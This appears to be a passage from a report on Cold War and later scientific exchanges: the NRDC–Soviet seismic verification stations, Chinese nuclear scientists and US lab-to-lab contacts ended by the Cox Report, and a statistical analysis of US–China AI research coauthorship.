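In April 1986 von Hippel visited Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze with a group of legislators. The meeting was polite but produced no clear result. Von Hippel then took the group to Velikhov, who began by asking, "Do you have any good ideas?" They agreed to hold a workshop in Moscow the next month.

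The workshop considered three plans. One required Reagan to join the moratorium and another needed support from the American government. The NRDC could start at once with private money, so its plan won, although the project borrowed a station design and its scientific director from the other two. On 28 May the NRDC and the Soviet Academy agreed to set up three stations around each country's main test site.

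Velikhov had sought government approval over a weekend. The defense ministry and the ministry that built nuclear weapons opposed agreements with the United States on monitoring tests. *An appreciation*, an obituary of Velikhov by von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues (2025), reports strong opposition in the Politburo as well. Velikhov told the Americans to "come right back" while they still could, and they returned about six weeks later with 20 tons of equipment.

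Most of this story comes from participants' accounts, often given decades later, and the obituary cites Velikhov's memoir. It is hard to know whether his opponents could have stopped the project if the Americans had been slower. Still, Gorbachev's foreign ministry and the Academy of Sciences gave opposite answers to much the same proposal within a few months. Gorbachev's interest in a test ban made the project possible but did not guarantee that an official would approve it.

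### Instruments in Kazakhstan

The team set up its first station at Karkaralinsk on 9 July 1986 and later added two more, at Bayanaul and Karasu. The three formed a triangle around the test site near Semipalatinsk, at distances of 200 to 300 kilometers by the Russian account. The Soviet military barred the Americans from the test site, but the Soviet side gave them geological and seismic data and let them choose where to put the stations.

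They began with portable instruments on the surface. Crews then drilled holes up to 100 meters deep for more sensitive seismometers, because there is less noise at depth. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987) describes an early recording of a seismic event 626 kilometers away on 21 July. The recording contained clear high-frequency signals up to at least 30 hertz, which suggested that seismic waves lost little energy crossing this rock.

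In September 1987, fourteen American scientists and their Soviet colleagues set off three chemical explosions of 10 or 20 tons each to test the network, as Cochran reports in *The US National Resources Defense Council/Soviet Academy of Sciences Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (1989). They set off one of the three on the test site, which had been off limits the year before.

Amramina and Pilipenko describe a scheduled explosion at which the recording needle moved two minutes early. Many people in the room thought the charge had gone off too soon, but an American seismologist quickly recognized the signal as a distant earthquake, possibly in the western Pacific. The explosion took place on time, and its waves arrived about 25 seconds later.

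### The return visit

Soviet seismologists came to the United States in November 1986 to choose sites around the Nevada test range. The administration would let them visit the sites only if they also watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of CORRTEX, which measures an explosion with a cable buried near it. It wanted the Soviet government to accept CORRTEX as the way to check the 150-kiloton limit. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) complains that the administration was using the visit to force its own agenda on the Soviet government.

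The Soviet side replied that a team of seismologists was the wrong delegation for such a demonstration. The State Department kept the seismologists out of Nevada, so they chose the station sites from documents. The American network started up in early 1988, about a year behind schedule. Soviet scientists were able to visit Nevada that year.

American officials were divided over the project. The NRDC's chairman, Adrian DeWind, had contacts in the administration who helped speed up export permits for the seismometers, and the group reported "quiet encouragement" from some officials. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, publicly criticized the project. One of his aides later said that Perle's office had made verification its main public objection to a test ban, and that the NRDC was trying to undermine that argument.

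This suspicion differs from the one in the pessimistic prediction. Perle's office feared that the project would succeed, and the aide did not mention leaks. But the project, though small and about restraint, did transfer some technical skill to the Soviet Union. Soviet seismologists had found American equipment more advanced and readier for use, and they developed their own digital system to match it.

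### What the measurements proved

The results supported those who thought a ban could be verified. Three stations at that distance could detect explosions of about 0.01 kilotons, or 10 tons, and locate them within 3 to 5 kilometers. Explosions in Kazakhstan produced signals more than twice as strong as those from explosions of the same size in Nevada.

With a detection threshold of 10 tons, the network might just have detected the muffled 3-kiloton test in the earlier example, even with the implausible factor of 300. That holds only near the test site, and a government that wanted to cheat could dig its cavern somewhere else. Single events could also be hard to identify. Smith reports in *Geosciences* that data from the surrounding region were not enough to identify a tremor near the Soviet Union's Arctic test site on 1 August 1986, during the moratorium, and that more distant stations later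 showed it was an earthquake.

The private project also could not settle on its own the accusation that Soviet tests had exceeded the 150-kiloton limit, because seismologists needed nuclear explosions of known size. The two governments provided them in 1988, when they measured one test at each site with CORRTEX. Amramina and Pilipenko conclude that the Soviet Union never broke the limit at Semipalatinsk. They work at the institute that ran the Soviet side of the project, so they are not neutral, but American specialists had reached the same conclusion before the stations existed.

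They also acknowledge that specialists already knew most of the results. They think the experiment was mainly valuable as a public demonstration, which made it harder for politicians to choose whichever expert suited them.

### From Karkaralinsk to Congress

On 8 August 1986, a month after the first station began work, Representative Edward Markey showed a seismogram from Kazakhstan on the House floor. The House then adopted its first binding moratorium, voting to cut off money for tests above one kiloton for a year, provided that the Soviet Union also refrained. Markey's aide Christopher Paine, who had attended the Moscow workshop, says in Columbia University's *Christopher Paine Oral History* that even supporters of a test ban had thought the measure had no chance of passing.

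By then the Americans had a few weeks of data from temporary instruments, far too little to prove that a ban could be verified. Moderate Democrats had been impressed instead by the Soviet government's decision to let the instruments in. Years of public campaigning against the arms race, among other things, also helped the measure, so the project was probably one of several causes of the vote.

House and Senate negotiators dropped the measure that autumn, and the Soviet moratorium ended after 1986 without the United States joining it. In 1990 a new protocol to the 1974 treaty allowed inspections and the use of seismic stations inside the testing country. Verification had by then become a much smaller problem, but the government still wanted to test. According to van der Vink and Paine, the Bush administration wanted an undefined waiting period before it would consider further limits.

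Congress forced a halt to American nuclear testing in 1992. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996, ten years after American scientists set up their first seismic station near the Soviet test site. The United States has never ratified the treaty, and it has not entered into force.

The case that the project set a precedent for inspections is somewhat stronger. Von Hippel argued in 1989 that it showed Soviet willingness to accept monitoring on Soviet territory before the two countries agreed in 1987 to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles. Evangelista lists the acceptance of intrusive inspections among the full or partial successes of the transnational movements. But Gorbachev's policy of openness could explain both the stations and the later inspections, so the fact that the stations came first does not show that they led to the inspections.

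### Why so few people were enough

The missile-defense talks had depended on persuasion, and an official who distrusted the scientists could ignore their reports. The seismic project gave both sides the same records of ground motion. At Deep Springs, California, Soviet specialists installed their own system beside the American one so that either side could compare the two. Governments could still dispute what the records meant, but they no longer had to take each other's word for what the instruments had detected.

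The project needed very few people. Velikhov had access to Gorbachev, the NRDC could raise the estimated $2.4 million for the first year, and a small team of seismologists could do the work. Many more joint papers between American and Soviet scientists would not have given Cochran another contact with Velikhov's access.

Research ties mostly came after policy contacts. The 1987 article by Berger and colleagues had ten American and six Soviet authors, who worked together because a policy channel had produced an agreement. But Velikhov already knew American physicists from his own field and had visited Princeton's fusion laboratory several times.

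It may also have helped that the Soviet Union had few American contacts. Von Hippel suspects that Soviet officials invited him partly because the Federation of American Scientists sounded as if it spoke for the whole profession, though it had only about 5,000 members. With thousands of American contacts in the country, someone would probably have corrected this impression. Von Hippel also thinks that Gorbachev's allies used such visitors to show opponents at home that the world supported Gorbachev.

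## American-trained Chinese scientists and nuclear exchanges with China, 1950–1999

China's nuclear and missile programs depended partly on people who had studied in the United States, whereas most of the Soviet scientists who came to Pugwash had built their careers at home. Some of the Chinese scientists' former classmates had stayed in the United States, so Chinese and American scientists knew each other long before anyone asked them to discuss arms control. Although it started badly, this is the Cold War case that most resembles the present situation in AI.

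### The case against Qian Xuesen

Qian Xuesen came to the United States in 1935 on a scholarship and earned his doctorate at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). He helped found the group that became the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, advised the Air Force, and went to Germany in 1945 to question rocket engineers. In 1949 he applied for American citizenship. In June 1950 FBI agents questioned him about communist friends, and the government revoked his security clearance.

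The evidence concerned the late 1930s, when Qian attended gatherings at the home of a Caltech colleague, Sidney Weinbaum. The FBI regarded these as meetings of a Communist Party cell. Former Los Angeles police officers linked Qian's name to the party's membership records, but he denied ever joining. When he tried to leave for China that summer, customs officers seized about 1,800 pounds of his books and papers. Newspapers reported that they included secret codes, which turned out to be tables of logarithms. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, and Iris Chang's 1995 biography, *Thread of the Silkworm*, found no proof that he was a spy.

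Immigration officials ordered Qian Xuesen deported as a former communist, but the government refused to let him go because of what he knew. He spent two weeks in detention and about five years restricted to the Los Angeles area. In 1955 the United States let him leave during negotiations over American prisoners in China. He went on to lead China's missile program, which test-fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead in 1966.

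Dan Kimball, a senior Navy official who had tried to keep Qian in the country, later called the episode the stupidest thing the United States had ever done. It is hard to say how many years Qian saved China, because Soviet engineers also supplied missiles and training in the late 1950s, and other Chinese scientists went home without any pressure. But deporting him made little sense, since officials who feared his knowledge had every reason to keep him. Delaying his departure for five years protected only the knowledge that became outdated in that time.

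Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, from 1986 to 1997. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026), he discusses later Chinese visitors and says he thinks China cared less about particular secrets than about how Americans organize research, because facts about a weapon soon become outdated while a way of working can last. By that standard, Qian's knowledge of how Americans organize research was more valuable to China than any weapon secrets.

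### Out of Pugwash and back

Zhou Peiyuan, a physicist who earned his doctorate at Caltech in 1928, attended the first Pugwash conference in 1957 and took part until the Moscow meeting of 1960. Chinese scientists then stayed away for about twenty-five years. China had broken with the Soviet Union and was building its own bomb, and its leaders suspected that arms control would help the two strongest powers stay ahead.

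The nuclear physicist Zhu Guangya made this argument in 1963, when Premier Zhou Enlai asked him for a report on the new test-ban treaty. Zhu called the ban "a big scam", according to the historian Zuoyue Wang's *Controlled Exchanges* (2019). The United States and the Soviet Union had already done most of the tests they needed and could still do the rest underground. China had not yet exploded its first bomb and needed to test it in the atmosphere. Zhu advised the government to master underground testing quickly. His reasoning was sound from China's position, and trust between physicists would not have removed his objection.

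China therefore took no part in Pugwash during the debate over missile defense, but some personal ties lasted. Jerome Wiesner, who had been President Kennedy's science adviser, knew Zhou Peiyuan from Pugwash and renewed the acquaintance when he visited China in 1974. Chinese scientists returned to the conferences in 1985. Hecker reports that by 1994 a vice president of the academy that designs China's nuclear weapons had represented his country at Pugwash seminars in Beijing.

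### How a particle physicist reached the bomb makers

The US National Academy of Sciences opened a more direct channel. Its Committee on International Security and Arms Control (CISAC) held private talks with Soviet scientists during the 1980s, and its chairman, Wolfgang Panofsky, wanted similar talks with China. Panofsky had directed Stanford's particle accelerator laboratory, and the Chinese government had made him its official adviser on a new collider in Beijing. T. D. Lee, a Chinese-American Nobel laureate at Columbia University, had recommended him.

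Lee also knew Zhu Guangya. In 1946 China's Nationalist government had sent the two of them and several other students to the United States to learn how to make atomic bombs. American secrecy rules made that impossible, so they studied physics that was open to them. Lee stayed in the United States, while Zhu earned a doctorate at the University of Michigan and went home in 1950, the year Qian lost his clearance. Zhu later became the chief organizer of China's bomb project.

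On 23 May 1988 Panofsky met about thirty Chinese scientists in Beijing. The only other American was a student taking notes. The Chinese participants included Yu Min, the chief designer of China's hydrogen bomb, and Chen Nengkuan, who had returned from the United States in 1955 and worked on the detonation of atomic bombs. Panofsky argued that the ABM Treaty was especially good for China, whose small nuclear force could remain a deterrent as long as nobody built a large defense against it. His hosts also asked who paid for his committee, and he told them private foundations did. When they asked whether its advice influenced the government, he admitted that he could not be certain.

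China had no private body of this kind, and the meeting ended without a commitment. Zhu, whose approval Panofsky needed, had not come. Lee arranged a lunch for Panofsky and Zhu the next day, and Zhu promised to do his best. Lee also wrote to Nie Rongzhen, a marshal with influence over nuclear policy, to vouch for Panofsky. Wang cannot tell whether the letter worked.

The first formal meeting took place that October, after Zhu obtained clearance from the Central Military Commission, China's highest military authority. Zhu, the head of the weapons program, stayed out of the sessions, but the Chinese scientists reported to him every night and he suggested what they should ask and say. This gave him a same-day account of what the Americans had said. Moscow had managed its Pugwash delegates in much the same way, with the same advantage.

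The violent suppression of the Tiananmen protests in June 1989 interrupted the talks. They resumed in October 1991 in Irvine, California, where Zhu led the Chinese delegation on his first visit to the United States since 1950. He told the Americans that the world had exaggerated the military significance of nuclear weapons, and he supported pledges never to use them first. That year China set up a permanent counterpart to CISAC, chaired by Zhu.

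### What came of the talks

China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. Richard Garwin, the longest-serving member of the American committee, counted the signing of the test ban among the achievements of the talks. Wang is more cautious about crediting the talks, because they were confidential and much of the Chinese archive remains closed.

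China wanted to keep the right to set off peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers had once hoped to use for large excavations. Panofsky's committee argued against them by citing American and Soviet failures, and Panofsky believed that this probably helped to change China's position before it joined the 1992 treaty. He Zuoxiu, a Chinese physicist who had supported such explosions, changed his mind, but he said the pollution they caused was the reason and denied that Panofsky had persuaded him. Medeiros (2001) lists an exception for peaceful explosions among the points on which the two governments still differed when the test-ban negotiations began in 1994, so if the American scientists did persuade their Chinese colleagues, the Chinese government was slow to follow.

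Understanding arms control also helped the weapons program. In 1986, before the talks with CISAC, Zhu and his colleagues expected a comprehensive test ban and convinced the government to speed up its underground tests. When Washington proposed a ban in 1992, they won approval for a second accelerated series. It ended on 29 July 1996, hours before China announced a moratorium. They could foresee a ban without Panofsky, but regular conversations with well-connected Americans probably helped them judge the timing, even if nobody revealed a weapon design.

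The most lasting result may have been a group of Chinese experts with a professional interest in restraint. Zhu created it by expanding the arms control staff and starting to train students in the physics of arms control. The group comes fairly close to what Haas calls an epistemic community, but everyone in Zhu's group worked for the government, and no Chinese participant at the May 1988 meeting directly questioned Chinese policy.

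### From visits to a laboratory program

Contact between the weapons laboratories also grew out of ordinary physics. The American Foreign Service Association traces relationships between senior weapons scientists to civilian exchanges around 1979. One older friendship went back to Copenhagen, where Ray Nix, an American, and Yang Fujia, from Fudan University in Shanghai, worked in the same research group in 1964. Nix later joined Los Alamos. Yang visited the laboratory in 1978 and spent the next sixteen years introducing its scientists to people in China's weapons program, with which he had closer ties than the Americans realized.

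Both countries used these visits to learn about each other's weapons. Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, toured the Lop Nur test site in the early 1980s and, with his hosts' permission, took rock samples home for the laboratory to analyze. In 1990 five more Americans visited Lop Nur. Two were nuclear weapons scientists, and the other three had links to American intelligence. According to Hecker, the Chinese hosts knew this.

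Hecker first visited China in 1994. The Soviet collapse had raised fears about poorly guarded bomb material, and he saw lax security at a civilian nuclear institute in Beijing. He proposed starting with basic research, which he considered the best way to build trust, and working toward the safety of nuclear weapons. The State Department approved a narrower program on arms control and nonproliferation.

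According to Prindle's *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (1998), officials from six government bodies supervised the American scientists but did not take part in the exchanges, and no American money went to China. Hecker complains that Los Alamos lost the close ties it had built with Chinese weapons designers because of this supervision.

The main project concerned ways to protect and account for nuclear material. An insider can remove a little material at a time from a guarded vault, so a good system also controls who enters and measures the material often enough to reveal a loss. In the summer of 1998 the two sides demonstrated such a system for a week at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, in a vault-like room with real nuclear material. The Chinese scientists supplied instruments that use neutrons to estimate how much material is in an unopened container. The Americans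 supplied physical sensors, a computer to control entry and display alarms, and accounting software. They wanted to show Chinese officials and nuclear managers that the parts could work together.

The verification projects made less progress. American scientists and a Beijing institute began comparing methods for tracing radioactive material in the air back to its source, which could help expose a secret test. The Americans had proposed in 1996 to record mining blasts in both countries so that seismologists would recognize them. China's weapons academy replied that this was outside its work, and the institute that had run China's nuclear tests declined because it feared the data might reveal the size of past explosions. Ten years earlier, Velikhov had won permission for seismometers near the Soviet test site, but the Chinese scientists, despite their many American acquaintances, apparently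 had no patron willing or able to get similar permission.

Still, the exchanges reached people diplomats could not. When the laboratories held a workshop on export controls in Beijing in August 1997, eighteen scientists traveled 28 hours from the weapons academy's base in Sichuan to attend. The US embassy considered the workshop its only access to the military side of China's nuclear complex.

### What the Cox committee alleged

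In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. That October the committee also began investigating espionage at the weapons laboratories. In 1995 an informant had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had detailed information on the W-88, an American warhead for submarine missiles.

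The committee completed a classified report in January 1999 and published a version of it in May. The chapter *PRC Theft of U.S. Nuclear Warhead Design* accused China of stealing secrets about seven American warheads and using them to build and test modern weapons. It said China's methods included extensive contact with laboratory scientists, espionage and the study of unclassified publications. Elsewhere, the report presumed that the old spying allegations against Qian Xuesen were true.

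The Cox committee wrote that visits under the exchange program gave Chinese scientists opportunities to meet American colleagues outside official sessions, which made it easier to target weapons scientists. It also complained that the government had never properly weighed the risks against the benefits. In *The Cox Report and the US*, Di Capua (1999), who worked at the Livermore weapons laboratory, quotes these passages and takes them to mean that the program was a pipeline for secrets, a stronger claim than the committee made in them. Di Capua replies that the organizers had recognized the risk from the beginning and acted to control it, and that the committee ignored this.

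### What investigators established

A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the damage for the Director of Central Intelligence. It confirmed that China had obtained classified weapons information through espionage, including at least basic design information about the W-88, and that this had probably sped up some of its work. But the panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones, and it found no effect yet on the missiles China had deployed. A group of Stanford scholars concluded that the committee got some important facts wrong and drew unwarranted conclusions. The committee overstated what China had gained from the theft.

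The exchange program cannot have been the source of the W-88 information, because the informant appeared in 1995, before the program's workshops began in 1996. Leaks through earlier scientific contacts are harder to rule out. Peter Lee, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, pleaded guilty in 1997 to giving Chinese scientists classified information about laser fusion during a 1985 trip to China.

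Public attention settled instead on Wen Ho Lee, a specialist in weapons computer codes at Los Alamos who was born in Taiwan and had earned his doctorate in Texas. On 6 March 1999 the *New York Times* reported that China had stolen secrets from Los Alamos and that the FBI suspected a Chinese-American scientist there. Two days later the government announced that it had fired Lee. His contacts had helped make him a suspect. When the Chinese weapons designer Hu Side visited Los Alamos in February 1994, he greeted Lee warmly, although Lee had never reported meeting him. The laboratory program grew out of the same visit.

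Prosecutors accused Lee of moving large amounts of restricted data to an insecure computer, but never charged him with passing anything to China. They persuaded a judge to hold him in solitary confinement without bail. In September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge released him with an apology. The *Times* admitted that month that it had trusted government sources too much.

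Hecker, who was Lee's director for eleven years, still calls Lee's security violations egregious. Lee broke serious rules, but nobody has proved that he was a spy. Critics of the China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign that began in 2018, later made the same complaint that talk of espionage had ended in lesser charges.

### What the break cost

The laboratory program stopped in 1999. Congress and federal agencies strongly discouraged contact, and the Chinese government cut its ties with the American weapons laboratories. In January 2004 Hu Side told Hecker that he wanted to resume cooperation, but that a Chinese general required a letter from a senior American official saying the past work had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who ran the US nuclear weapons agency, could get the Bush administration to accept "legal" but not "beneficial".

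The wording mattered in Beijing because the accusations had done damage there too. Many Chinese people believed their famous weapons scientists had relied on stolen designs, and Hu said the affair had hurt him personally. Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014) describes the physicist Hui Zhang's later appeal to restart the exchanges with less sensitive work. The two governments never restored the program.

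The United States lost one of its few ways to learn about China's weapons complex and a chance to talk about accidents. After his early contacts, Hecker suspected that Chinese warheads were not "one-point safe", meaning that an accidental detonation at one point in the conventional explosive might set off a nuclear explosion. He had hoped to discuss this once easier projects had built trust. It is uncertain whether either government would have allowed that, and China was already working on weapon safety on its own. In 1996 it claimed to have successfully tested a device with explosives that are much harder to set off by accident.

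Some of the work continued through civilian institutions. American laboratories held another demonstration with the China Institute of Atomic Energy in 2005, and before the 2008 Beijing Olympics the two countries improved security at eleven facilities with radioactive material. Hecker believes that China's military sites benefited too, but the Americans no longer had the direct contact needed to check. The end of the American program did not isolate Chinese weapons scientists, who continued a collaboration with Russian institutes that had begun in 1992. That collaboration concentrated on physics relevant to weapons and apparently included little work on security or smuggling.

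### The same ties as introduction and as evidence

Wang argues that trust formed in high-energy physics helped overcome Chinese resistance to arms-control talks. The order of events supports this, since Panofsky was advising on the collider before he proposed the talks, and Lee could bring him together with Zhu because he had known both for years. Most of the joint research in Kazakhstan followed a political agreement, whereas research came first in China, so the Chinese case is better evidence that working ties can help create a policy channel. But China was also a decade or more behind in much of science, so its leaders valued Panofsky's visits and gave him a hearing on other subjects, which a country that has caught up has less reason to do.

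Investigators drew on the same personal histories. The case against Qian came from his social life at Caltech, and a friendly greeting counted against Wen Ho Lee. Anyone who can introduce an American weapons scientist to a Chinese one has access to both, so an investigator looking for a leak will naturally start with such people. Ancestry also seems to have mattered. Agnew toured a Chinese test site, where his hosts asked him many questions about Los Alamos and, by his own account, he told them very little. He did not become a suspect. Investigators did suspect Lee of spying for China, although he had not grown up there. The comparison is not exact, since Lee had copied secret files.

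The break fits the pessimistic prediction only in part. Chinese students came to American universities in large numbers in the 1990s, and the Cox Report did not stop them from coming. It did end a small, closely supervised program for keeping bomb material safe, which connected Chinese weapons scientists with the very laboratories under investigation. The National Academy's talks brought several of the same Chinese scientists together with Americans who had designed nuclear weapons, but the talks did not depend on access to the laboratories, and they continued after 1999.

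## Papers written jointly by American and Chinese institutions

In the 1990s a few dozen American and Chinese weapons scientists knew each other, and government officials supervised most of their meetings. AI researchers in the two countries now publish thousands of papers together every year.

American and Chinese researchers wrote more than 46,000 AI papers together in a decade, more than researchers from any other two countries, according to The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry*, which uses data from the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University. The decade probably ended in 2024, because the article treats the release of DeepSeek's R1 model as that week's news. Ellis (2025), in *New report shows China dominates in AI research*, describes a separate analysis of data from 2000 to 2024, which found that China was the strongest AI research partner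 of the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union.

Soviet and American scientists did some research together too. Ithaka S+R's *Global Science and the China Split* (2020) notes that scientific communication and even collaboration broadly continued through the Cold War. In the late 1950s, quotas allowed the two academies of sciences a few dozen visits a year. This is only a rough guide to the scale of joint research, because a visit can lead to several papers or to none. If every visit had produced one paper, the yearly total would have been around one percent of the recent yearly average of joint American-Chinese papers in AI alone.

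The present network is far denser than the Soviet–American one by count, but it looks much thinner as a share of research. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is one of the main gatherings in machine learning. In *An analysis of 5,290 AI research papers at NeurIPS*, written for WIRED, Knight found American–Chinese collaboration in 141 of the 5,290 papers at the 2025 conference, compared with 134 of 4,497 the year before. He used OpenAI's coding tool Codex, which may have misread some affiliations.

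The number of joint papers rose by 5 percent while the conference grew by 18 percent, so their share fell from 3.0 to 2.7 percent. That drop could easily be chance, since a fall at least this large would occur in about one year in six even if the underlying rate had stayed the same. The count also covers only accepted papers. According to NeurIPS (2025), the conference received 21,575 submissions, and these figures don't show how many of the rejected ones were joint.

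Researchers' impressions can differ a good deal from the totals. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University who was communications chair for the 2025 conference, says in The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) that he has observed "very few, if any" collaborations between the two countries. This is compatible with 46,000 joint papers, because at a rate of 2.7 percent, someone whose colleagues wrote thirty NeurIPS papers would expect fewer than one to be joint.

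### How many joint papers would chance produce?

Whether 3 percent is low depends on the comparison. One possible baseline is the share of papers that would be joint if nationality played no part in the choice of coauthors.

This calculation starts with national totals. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* lists 12,046 entries for China and 9,058 for the United States. The conference accepted only about 5,300 papers, so these numbers presumably count every author of every paper. *The New Map of Frontier AI Research at NeurIPS 2025* (Praas, Balland and colleagues, 2025), which analyzes all accepted papers, also ranks China first.

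The eight countries with the most entries in Paper Copilot's list have 26,167 between them, 46 percent from China and 35 percent from the United States. Both shares are slightly too high because the total leaves out countries with fewer entries. Paper Copilot probably counts Hong Kong as part of China. It does not list Hong Kong separately, although the list goes down to Australia, with 455 entries, and the Chinese University of Hong Kong alone has 439.

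If each country's share of papers matched its share of authors, and having a Chinese author didn't affect a paper's chance of having an American one, we would expect 0.46 × 0.35 × 5,290, or about 850, joint papers. Knight found 141, about a sixth of that.

This baseline greatly exaggerates the gap. Most scientists write papers with colleagues who work nearby, and a team in one laboratory normally lists institutions in only one country. The same calculation would therefore show "missing" papers between almost any two countries, even friendly ones.

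Because most collaboration is domestic, a fairer baseline uses only international collaboration. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studied 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences and found that the United States accounted for about 35 percent of international collaboration in 2020–2024 and China for about 30 percent. Suppose, for illustration, that NeurIPS papers contained 1,000 partnerships between two countries, and that the United States and China filled 35 and 30 percent of the places in them. Random pairing would produce 2 × 0.35 × 0.30 × 1,000 = 210 American–Chinese partnerships, with the 2 included because either country can take either place. The 141 joint papers would then be about two-thirds of the expected number. With 2,000 partnerships, the expected number would be 420, and 141 would be about a third of it.

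### The null model of Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel

A *null model* is a randomized version of a network that shows how strong each link would be if partners were chosen without regard to nationality. Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026) built one for AI research in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, using the same logic as the fairer baseline.

Raw counts of joint papers can mislead about how important a partner is to a country's research. In 2021 Italian researchers wrote 198 AI papers with French colleagues, and Tunisian researchers wrote only 52. But Italy had 3,630 international collaborations that year and Tunisia had 352, so France accounted for 5 percent of Italy's and almost 15 percent of Tunisia's.

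Their method had four steps.

1. They took 1,992,760 AI papers published from 1990 to 2021 from OpenAlex, an open database of scientific publications, and assigned them to countries by the authors' institutions. They also collected about 1.24 million other papers that cite them.
2. For each year they built a network of countries, in which the weight of a link is the number of papers two countries wrote together. A second network recorded citations between countries.
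3. They generated 500 random versions of each year's network. On average, each country kept its number of partner countries and its total number of collaborations, but its partners could change. Among all the probability distributions that meet these two conditions, they chose the most random one, which is the one with the highest Shannon entropy, *S* = −Σ *P*(*W*) ln *P*(*W*). Here *W* is a possible network and *P*(*W*) is its probability.
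4. For each pair of countries they compared the real number of joint papers, *w*, with the average and the standard deviation in the random networks. The result is a z-score, *z* = (*w* − E[*w*]) / σ[*w*].

The number of joint papers by American and Chinese researchers rose steadily, and since 2008 the two countries have written more papers together than any other pair. But the number expected from the random networks was larger and rose faster, so the z-score, which compares the actual number with the expected one, fell between 2000 and 2021. The z-score for citations between the two countries also fell over the same period.

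Gallo and colleagues call a tie significant if its average z-score from 2017 to 2021 was above 2, which means that two countries collaborated far more than chance would predict. The United States had significant ties with 46 countries and China with 17. They had none with each other, but that alone does not show that their tie was unusually weak.

The American–Chinese tie could hardly appear unusually weak under this null model, because its z-score cannot fall much below −1. For two countries that are almost certain to collaborate, the model's random numbers of joint papers follow a geometric distribution, whose standard deviation is nearly as large as its average. The z-score is therefore roughly the observed number divided by the expected number, minus 1. With invented numbers, 600 joint papers against an expected 1,000 would score about −0.4. If joint papers later rose to 2,000 but the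 expected number rose to 5,000, the score would be about −0.6. The number of joint papers would have more than tripled while the tie became weaker relative to chance, the pattern that Gallo and colleagues found.

Because the model produces a lot of variation, the researchers checked the result in two ways. They corrected for the variation in countries' totals between random networks, and tried a different randomization that swaps partners but keeps every total fixed. The United States and China moved apart in both checks, so this finding seems solid. The results for other countries are less stable. In the main analysis, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel grew closer to both the United States and China, but no country did so under the swapping method.

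Gallo and colleagues write that the two countries are "holding back" on collaboration, a stronger claim than the data support. The divergence began in the 2000s, long before the American government started investigating researchers with Chinese ties. Most of the largest producers of AI research also moved away from each other, including the largest in Europe, which had no comparable political quarrel. A country with many researchers of its own needs foreign ones less, and the null model does not account for this. The gap would probably exist without politics, though politics may have widened it.

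### When did growth stop?

Studies disagree about when joint research reached its turning point. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* puts the peak in 2019, as does a report by the data company Clarivate, summarized in Research Information's *China “reshaping global research networks”*. Georgetown's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) found that joint AI papers were still increasing in 2021. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a split into rival networks from 2022. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) reports opposite trends for the two countries.

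| Source | Research covered | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | AI, 2020–2021 | Number of joint papers | Up about 3 percent |
| *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* | AI, 1990–2021 | Share of each country's papers | Rising for the US, slightly down for China since 2017 |
| Gallo and colleagues | AI, 2000–2021 | Number compared with chance | Falling further below the expected number |
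| Zhang and colleagues | AI, 2000–2025 | Structure of the network | Peak phase in 2017–2021, split in 2022–2025 |
| ASPI | 74 technologies, 2005–2024 | Joint work relative to both countries' output | Peak in 2019, then back toward the 2005 level |
| Research Information | All fields | Collaboration with the US | Down since 2019 |

Much of the disagreement arises because the sources cover different fields and years. ETO was responding to a Japanese government report which found that American–Chinese papers in all fields fell by 5 percent in 2021. Joint AI papers still increased that year. Li and colleagues cite a Stanford report according to which they roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021, but grew by only 2.1 percent in 2021, the slowest growth of the period. Growth in AI collaboration had therefore almost stopped by 2021, and a split starting in 2022 is plausible.

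ETO's increase is harder to reconcile with another statement by Marina Zhang, who led the study of the split. According to The Wire China, her research found that the American–Chinese partnership in AI peaked in 2019. Her team used 1.4 million publications from the Web of Science, while ETO combines several sources, so a change of a few percent may appear in one dataset and not the other. The peak could also refer to joint papers' share of the total, which can fall while their number rises.

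The trends for the two countries are opposite because joint papers are measured as a share of each country's own output. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) gives China 35.91 percent of the world's AI publications in 2025 and the United States 12.01 percent. If joint papers made up 1 percent of the world total, they would be more than 8 percent of American papers but less than 3 percent of Chinese ones. When Chinese output grows faster than joint work, joint papers become a smaller share of Chinese research, even if they become a larger share of American research.

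The competing predictions about dense ties depend on different measures. The risk of a leak depends on the number of ties, and in 2021 the number of joint AI papers was still near its peak. Entanglement, Nye's reason for expecting restraint, depends more on the share of each country's research that is joint. By that measure, the United States has more at stake than China, whose dependence has been falling.

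ASPI's finding of a return to 2005 describes a ratio rather than the amount of joint research. Its researchers divided joint work by the geometric average of the two countries' total output, √(*R*₁ × *R*₂), and gave less weight to papers that also had authors from other countries. Their dataset of more than seven million papers has five times as many from 2024 as from 2005. China's share rose from 13 percent to nearly 40 percent in that time, so Chinese output grew about fifteenfold. Even if American output had not grown, the denominator would have become nearly four times as large, so a complete return to the 2005 ratio would still leave nearly four times as much joint research as in 2005.

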